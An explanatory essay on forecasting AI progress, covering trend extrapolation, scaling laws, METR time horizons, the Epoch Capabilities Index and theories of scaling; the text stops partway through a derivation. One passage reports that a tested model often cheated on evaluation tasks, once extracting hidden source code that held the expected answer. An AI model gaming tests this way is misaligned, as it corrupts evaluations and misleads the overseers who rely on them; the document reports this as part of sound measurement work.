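# Forecasting AI progress from its causes and from trend lines

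## Two ways to forecast AI progress and the terms they share

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, or when they will first manage a particular task. Most recent forecasts concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. There are two broad forecasting methods. Trend extrapolation takes a score, such as the share of questions the best model answers correctly on a fixed test, and extends its past path into the future without modelling what causes it. Causal forecasting starts from the inputs that make models better, mainly computing power, training data and improved algorithms. The forecaster estimates how much of each input developers will have, then uses a stated relation between inputs and results to predict capability. The two methods tend to give similar forecasts while the inputs keep growing at their usual pace,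 but different ones when an input starts growing faster or runs short. People most want forecasts in those cases, because they want to know whether progress could become very rapid and whether something will stop it.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that the methods suit different tasks. He thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable guide to how fast AI will improve at tasks it already does passably. For tasks that AI cannot do or does very badly, he prefers to reason from resources: how much computation the human brain needs for the task, how much training data exists, and how much it takes to score an attempt. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is a famous example of such reasoning, and Erdil makes his own estimate from the brain and evolution. He expects most of AI's future economic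 gains to come from tasks it cannot yet perform, so he thinks a forecaster who only extrapolates will badly underestimate what is coming.

Part of the reason is that test scores have a floor and a ceiling. A score typically stays near the floor for years, climbs, then flattens out near the top, so a forecaster who has seen only the early flat stretch has no upward trend to extend. Erdil gives the examples of remote office work and robotics. Good tests of either hardly existed when he wrote, and he thought that extending the available scores in a straight line might put mastery decades or even centuries away.

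### Where extrapolation misled people

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years. He assumed progress would continue at the same rate and estimated that reaching that level would take a century or more. Erdil cites this as a standard use of extrapolation by an economist, then discusses cases that went wrong in a different way.

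Erdil's main example is *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), an influential estimate of which jobs computers could take over. He quotes their statement that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning, which trains a network on examples and needs no hand-written rules, overturned that statement within a decade. Language models now do many tasks even though nobody understands their internal computations.

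The pages around the quoted sentence complicate this reading. Frey and Osborne also argued that automation was already spreading beyond rule-based work to any task with enough data for pattern recognition. They thought even software engineering might soon be largely automatable, since algorithms could learn to write programs from big databases of code. They expected engineering bottlenecks in perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence to hold automation back. Their paper was therefore partly a causal forecast, with data as the input, and its claim about creative work has turned out to be the least accurate part. A decade later, Frey and Osborne recalled having "firmly believed" that creative and social tasks would stay safe "in the absence of major leaps", but models that write essays and generate images arrived anyway. In the Oxford Martin School's *Generative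 AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts*, Frey nevertheless said he expected the 2013 bottlenecks to keep constraining automation, again absent major breakthroughs. His forecast depends heavily on that condition, and whether a breakthrough is coming is much of what one would want a forecast to predict.

Between about 2012 and 2019, the dominant technique was supervised learning, which trains a system on examples paired with the right answers. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb accordingly described AI systems as "prediction machines", a technology that makes prediction cheap. Erdil objects that people who adopted this view expected future AI to be a better supervised learner, but developers then switched to training on raw, unlabelled text and got systems that write and draw. The phrase is still defensible because language models do predict text,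 though few people guessed how much else a good enough text predictor could do.

Ng (2016), then head of AI at the Chinese company Baidu, wrote *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* for executives in the same period. He wrote that almost all recent progress was of one type, in which software takes an input and quickly produces a simple response. His rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than one second of thought, such as spotting suspicious behaviour on a security video. Erdil reprints the article's table of AI capabilities and points out that it omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. The article is weak evidence of a failed forecast, since Ng was describing the products of 2016 and allowed that a breakthrough might come. But it does show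 how little of the 2025 list a well-placed expert could have predicted by starting from what worked in 2016.

Erdil finds the same habit in a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction of the calculation, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wage bill, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Labour is half the cost of those tasks, so a 30% saving on labour cuts their cost by 15%, a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives roughly 0.8%. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for better versions of 2024's language models, but he objects to holding the 20% fixed for a decade.

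Only Hanson in this list extended a rate of progress. The others assumed that the kind of task AI could do would stay the same. The examples therefore support Erdil on new abilities, but they are not much evidence about whether the trend in scores on an existing test will change. Erdil also chose the examples to make a point and did not compare them with a similar list of failed resource-based forecasts, so his case for the resource method rests more on argument than on its record.

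### How developers make a language model

Forecasting AI progress from resources requires knowing how developers use them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, then filter it and remove duplicates. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During pretraining, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

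Post-training comes next. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and a reward scores its attempts. The reward may reflect what human judges prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Erdil grants that Frey and Osborne's remark about clearly specified problems is still partly true, because a clear criterion of success makes RL easier to apply. Developers also use synthetic data, which is training examples produced by a model, in post-training.

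A finished model uses computing power every time it runs, and developers can choose to use more. Reasoning systems write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and in 2025 such systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. Bengio and colleagues report that larger pretraining runs still help, but that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. A causal forecast that counts only pretraining leaves those gains out.

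### Compute, loss and efficiency

Compute means computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

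Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. If the model gave the token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave one tenth, the loss is 2.3. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens. It can never reach zero, because the next word of a text is not always predictable, and the part that no amount of scale removes is called the irreducible loss.

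A scaling law is a formula that links loss to model size, data or compute. The usual form is a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always shrinks the result by the same proportion:

L = E + a · C^(−b)

L is the loss, E the irreducible loss and C the training compute, while a and b are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. If b were 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute would leave 89% of the reducible loss, and a hundredfold increase would leave 79%. The loss would keep falling, but each further 11% cut in the reducible loss would take ten times as much additional compute as the one before. The formula doesn't predict downstream performance, which is how well the model does on tasks people care about. Predicting that from the loss requires a second, less reliable relation.

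Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and better algorithms improve it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of tests.

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one number by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If developers now need a fifth of the compute they needed in 2023 for the same performance, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today counts as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, the amount needed to match it with 2023 methods. This measure is convenient, but it is accurate only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they help large runs more than small ones, so no single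 multiplier is right for them.

### Three levels of forecast

With these terms the contrast between extrapolation and causal forecasting turns out to be a matter of degree. There are at least three levels:

- A first-principles forecast derives the relation between inputs and results from theory. A researcher might start from assumptions about the statistics of language and deduce how fast loss must fall as the training text grows, before training anything. (Erdil uses "first principles" more loosely, for any reasoning from resources.)
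- A fitted causal forecast measures the relation. Researchers train a series of models, fit a curve to the results, and read off what the curve gives for the inputs they expect in later years.
- Trend extrapolation leaves the inputs out and extends the results by date.

Most causal forecasts are of the fitted kind, because scaling laws are themselves fitted curves. The exponent b comes from a regression on past training runs, which doesn't guarantee that it will hold at a hundred times the compute. The literature doesn't always separate causal forecasts from trend lines clearly either. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat compute-based models and trend extrapolation as separate methods but include scaling laws under both. They see it as a strength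 of compute-based models that forecasters must state their assumptions, but warn that modest changes in those assumptions can move some of the resulting dates by decades. Trend extrapolation stays closer to observed data, but it assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

A fitted forecast requires two extrapolations. The forecaster has to extend the curve and also estimate future inputs, such as how much compute there will be in 2029. The easy way to estimate inputs is to extend their past growth, but the forecaster can also look for direct evidence, because chip factories, power stations and investment budgets can be counted years ahead. No such evidence exists today for future benchmark scores.

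### An invented example

Suppose that capability, on some index, rises by one unit for every tenfold rise in effective compute. Training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5x, so effective compute grows 10x:

yearly gain = log₁₀(4 × 2.5) = log₁₀(10) = 1 unit

The numbers are made up but plausible; Bengio and colleagues put the real rates at about 5x for compute and roughly 2x to 6x for efficiency. Plotting the index against the date gives a straight line that rises one unit a year, and modeling the inputs gives the same forecast.

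Now let growth in compute fall to 2x a year, perhaps because data centres earn less than investors hoped and companies cut spending. If efficiency keeps improving at 2.5x, the causal forecast becomes:

yearly gain = log₁₀(2 × 2.5) = log₁₀(5) ≈ 0.7 units

The trend line still predicts one unit of progress a year. After five years it reaches 5 units, while the causal forecast reaches 3.5, and developers would need 32 times their effective compute to get back to the trend line. The trend forecaster may also be slow to notice the shortfall, because in the first year it is 0.3 units, which ordinary differences between models could easily hide.

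The causal forecast could also be wrong for other reasons. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which use compute, so efficiency growth might slow too. If it fell to 1.5x a year, capability would rise by log₁₀(3), or just under half a unit, a year. Alternatively, developers might discover in the year compute slows that letting models reason for longer during use adds 0.3 units a year. Effective compute does not count that gain, so capability would keep rising by one unit a year and the trend line would be right, for reasons neither forecaster had considered. Both forecasts fit the scores from before compute slows equally well, so nobody could have used those scores to decide which forecast to trust.

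## What extrapolating test scores shows

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a score that keeps rising for years. Single tests rarely provide one, because new models often approach full marks within months or a few years. Researchers have therefore built scales that cover a much wider range of difficulty, and many recent arguments about the pace of AI use two of them. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI systems, publishes time horizons. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of dozens of tests into one score per model.

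### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task of just under an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster.

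METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where there are no usable times, someone estimates the length. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry gives the formula:

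p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task, while h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the model should succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found in their data.

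Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. To estimate the uncertainty in each horizon, it repeats the calculation on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The resulting intervals are wide. In a second note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

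### How the ECI combines benchmarks

METR runs its whole suite on every model it measures. The ECI has to work with whatever scores exist, and few models have taken all the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

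On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 1, a model of capability 2 scores 50%, and models of capability 3, 4 and 5 score 73%, 88% and 95%. In practice only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but they can be placed on the same scale because models released between them were scored on benchmarks from both periods.

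The capability scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set both using one benchmark, and Epoch's published index uses different numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Although the formula contains no dates, the best models' capability rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 of Ho's units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Capability also closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85), and a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon. Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it does not account for what drives the trend.

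### Doubling times and the shortage of long tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend, which depends heavily on where the data start. The last two columns below are simple arithmetic from METR's estimate at the time of a 5-hour-20-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5.

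| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 71 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 1,570 hours |

A working month is about 167 hours, so the forecasts run from under two working weeks to more than nine months. The shorter windows may be better guides to the current pace, but they contain few models. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the update, notes that METR's first suggestion of a faster trend from 2024 was based on six data points. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated pace. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, because estimates for older models fell (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) while those for recent models rose (by 55% for GPT-5).

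In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on large values of β that had made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model's 50% point lies near the suite's longest tasks, where a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. The doubling times in the table predate the fix, so they are probably a little too short.

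The correction had a small effect compared with the shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, none takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had human times for just five of those 31. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post about the original suite, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons moved during 2025. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, but Barry shows how unstable this estimate can be. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers it to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removes a few machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. Changing the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes also lowers the horizon, to 9 hours, because the curve no longer has to account for failures on easy tasks and can drop more steeply, reaching 50% sooner.

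Kwa responds that the long-run slope matters more than any one model's horizon. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even sizeable errors in human times should barely change the estimated doubling time since 2019. He agrees with a colleague that this argument is weaker for 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings, and a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration.

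By mid-2026 the suite could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and if it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That may well be right, but because METR used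 the trend to interpret the result, the result cannot also test whether the trend still holds.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how badly it predicted the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is a fairer test of a forecasting method than checking which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

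On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change.

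The pair of lines is partly causal, because it uses a fact about how developers built the models. Someone extrapolating in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. If developers switched once to a faster method, as the pair of lines suggests, progress should continue at the new rate until something else changes, whereas an accelerating curve gets steeper every year. The existing data favour the single switch only slightly over the accelerating curves.

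The three measures are also not independent evidence. They lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because software can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

A single strong model says even less about acceleration, as Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two. When outsiders converted the score to Epoch's scale, it was about on trend. Todd thought the likeliest explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating. (Later evidence is stronger: the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites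 a METR estimate that Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025.)

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Growth with a ceiling often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. If x is the value on that exponential path, an S-curve with the same start and a ceiling K is x / (1 + x/K). The table shows the exponential and two such S-curves, in hours.

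| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 3 | 512 | 339 | 84 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. All three paths fit within that margin at the end of year two, but by year four they differ by a factor of up to 42. The S-curve drops to half the exponential only when x equals K, and by then it is already at half its ceiling. Averaging over many models reduces the error somewhat, but it doesn't remove errors that all the models share because they were tested on the same tasks.

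Early data give poor estimates of the ceiling for the same reason. If the exponential path predicts 64 hours in year two and the measured value is 62, the formula gives a ceiling of about 2,000 hours. A measured value of 58 gives about 620 hours, and one of 64 or more gives no ceiling. METR declines to fit S-curves to its data on these grounds. It adds that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that for 2019 to March 2025 an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A long series can therefore rule out some shapes, but the recent data are less decisive. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis of the enlarged suite, fits four growth curves about equally well and gets very different forecasts from them.

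The trend could also underestimate future progress. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon, in which case growth must eventually become faster than exponential. There is little data on when that shift would start or how sharp it would be. He notes that changing only the assumption about this shift in one well-known forecasting model can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

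### Whether the scales have equal steps

The claim that progress is now twice as fast only makes sense if a unit of progress is the same size everywhere on the scale. Test scores may not meet this condition. They can show that one model is better than another, but going from 40% to 50% might take a much larger or smaller improvement than going from 50% to 60%.

The ECI has the same problem. In the earlier example, the models scoring 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are evenly spaced because the formula assumes a particular S-shaped relation between capability and score. A different S-shape might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently. The index also depends on the mix of benchmarks. If the tests that researchers added from 2024 onwards mostly measure step-by-step reasoning, the index could bend upwards when reasoning models arrive, even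 if abilities outside those tests improve at the old rate. This is an alternative explanation for part of Epoch's result, and it could affect several of the measures at once.

METR's answer is to measure in time. Eight hours is twice four hours under any statistical model, and people already price work by the hour. But a task's length depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Switching from contractors to maintainers would shrink every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged if that ratio were the same for every task, but nobody knows whether it is.

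Multiplying the length of a task by a given amount also doesn't always make it harder for a machine by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so most of the growth between them was in the range where difficulty barely changes. The trend over that period probably exaggerates how much models improved, and each doubling since then probably represents more improvement.

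Treating hours as a literal measure of ability implies, oddly, that the rise from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Most people would rather count doublings, but that is a choice about how to describe ability that doesn't follow from the data. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by predicting specific events, such as when a model will first complete half of a given set of 40-hour tasks. Such forecasts can be checked without deciding whether ability has doubled.

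### A constant chance of failure

Why should success fall with task length at all? In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tests a simple explanation: for each minute that a person would need for the task, the AI has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Success then decays with length like a radioactive substance. If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of finishing a task of length t is:

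p = 2^(−t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. The same rule gives a 90% horizon of 0.15h and a 99% horizon of about one seventieth of h. The rule would be useful if true, because METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. Kwa and colleagues' fivefold gap means a ratio of 80% to 50% horizon of 0.20. For Opus 4.6, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 50 minutes, but METR's standard fit gives about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is 0.10 of the 50% horizon. Part of the shortfall comes from the fitting. METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately but reads it off the same two-number curve as the 50% horizon, and a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten that curve. When Barry makes every AI model share one slope, the ratio for Opus 4.6 rises to about 0.19,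 and correcting the standard fit for errors in task length gives 0.17. The predicted 80% horizon is too high by a factor of less than two under either of these adjusted fits and more than three under the standard fit.

A likely reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for AI. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under a single constant failure rate, nearly all should have shown mixed results. The data could still be compatible with a constant failure rate within each kind of task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 16 hours. Each group obeys Ord's rule exactly, yet the combined 50% horizon is about 3 hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. In that case, a forecaster could not calculate high-reliability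 horizons without knowing the mix of tasks.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR warns against reading a time horizon as the length of job one can hand over to an AI. Its test tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are hard to grade. Horizons also vary by field, and those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

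Naam tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work in November 2026, after OpenAI and Google had published success rates for AI on their own staff's work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the AI's tools. He puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. Estimates that convert ECI scores into time horizons are higher still, at 33 times his OpenAI figure and 41 times his Google figure. He concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about current abilities.

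The multiples of 33 and 41 compare real work with a projection. Compared with the 4 hours measured for Mythos, the gaps are 15-fold and 27-fold, though the models differ. Naam also allows for experts being up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but Kwa and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 18 times. If the companies' task lengths refer to their own experienced staff, that range would make 4 hours of contractor time equal to 13 to 48 minutes of staff time, which includes the OpenAI figure and comes close to Google's. The difference in who was timed might therefore explain most of the gap, which would make the horizons less impressive but not wrong.

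OpenAI's data have weaknesses that could justify a downward adjustment. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that the success charts in OpenAI's September release left out uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. If many of the uncertain outcomes were failures, Naam's upward adjustment may be too generous.

His claim about speed matters more for forecasting, because a constant gap would only delay a trend. With growth of 6.9x a year, even a hundredfold gap takes about two years and five months to close. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. But staff choose which tasks to give to an AI, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving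 AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers were assigning more complex work as 2026 went on. If the half-hour jobs in October were harder than those in June, success at that length could stay flat while the models improved. Four months of data from one company are not enough to rule that out. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would be a better test.

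## Theories that derive scaling laws

Several growth curves fit past scores about equally well, but theory might provide an independent reason to prefer one. Theorists have tried to derive scaling laws from properties of the training data or the network, rather than fitting them to past training runs. If they succeeded, a forecaster could calculate the returns to more data or larger models before anyone paid for the training.

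The exponent matters most, because small differences in it have large effects. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times as much of the input, and with 0.05 it takes about a million times as much. A strict first-principles prediction would therefore give both the exponent and the shape of the curve, using only quantities that researchers can measure without training the models whose losses are being predicted. Deriving the shape but fitting the exponent to those losses is a much weaker result.

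### From word frequencies to a power law

In any large body of text, a few words are very common and many are rare. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive number (unrelated to the a in the earlier scaling formula). Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) showed that such frequencies can produce a power law even in a learner that only memorises.

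Hutter's learner sees labelled items one at a time and stores them. It answers correctly if it has seen the item before and otherwise makes an error. If item k turns up with probability p_k, the expected error after D examples is:

error = Σ p_k · (1 − p_k)^D

Each term is the chance that item k comes next, multiplied by the chance that it did not appear in the first D draws. Items with probability well above 1/D have almost certainly appeared already, so the error comes from the rarer ones. When p_k follows Zipf's law, the error falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

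Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to neural networks. They replace the memorised items with skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or doing a kind of arithmetic. A model has either learned a skill or not, and in the simplest version each prediction depends on a single skill. The text requires skills with Zipf-like frequencies, and models learn the commonest ones first. After n skills, the remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones:

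reducible loss ∝ Σ k^(−(1+a)), summed over k > n, ≈ n^(−a) / a

So the reducible loss falls as n^(−a). To find how many skills a given amount of data can teach, suppose a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of skill k, so the rarest skill the model can learn is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(1+a)), n grows as D^(1/(1+a)). Substituting this into n^(−a) gives:

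reducible loss ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

This is the same exponent as Hutter's. If a is 0.5, the exponent is one third, so with ten times the data the model learns 4.6 times as many skills and its reducible loss falls to 46% of what it was. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, so the loss falls with model size as N^(−a).

| a | Reducible loss left after 10x parameters | Left after 10x data |
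|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 83% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 32% |

In this model, the overall loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly, because the smooth curve is an average over a very large number of small jumps.

Not all data would give such a curve. Hutter found that if a limited number of items are all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error follows a power law with an exponent of 1, much steeper than in most experiments, where the exponent is usually below one half. He argues that no model with a fixed, finite number of parameters can explain these smaller exponents. He conjectures that any explanation needs data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something rarer left to learn.

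### Looking for the skills in trained models

To check the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues made an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles. Solving each one meant determining whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. They chose the puzzles' frequencies so that a was 0.4. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order from most to least common, and its average loss fell as a power law. The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicted 0.29 but the experiment gave 0.45, because rare puzzles took less extra training than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent. The paper offers alternatives, including one in which the time needed to learn n skills is proportional to n.

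Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on language using Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Across the six smaller models, loss fell as size increased, with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the seventh and largest model because it missed the curve. If the theory is right, skill frequencies should fall with a slope of −1.083 on logarithmic axes. Nobody has a list of a language model's skills, so they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, which is consistent with the theory given their estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2.

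That is a lenient test. A slope of −1.24 means that a is 0.24, so ten times the parameters would leave 58% of the reducible loss, whereas the measured exponent gives 83%. On the artificial puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method found about −1.1, an error more than three times the exponent they were trying to explain. The loss on most tokens also improves at several model sizes, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts a single jump. This might be because each token depends on many skills, but they accept that a smooth process could be the simpler explanation.

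### Geometry, random features and overlap

Other theories need no list of skills. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry. A trained network represents each input as a point, and they suppose that these points lie on a surface, or manifold, with d dimensions. The network has to approximate the right answer everywhere on it. Suppose N parameters let it divide the surface into N small regions of width s and fit a straight-line approximation in each:

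N ∝ s^(−d), so s ∝ N^(−1/d)

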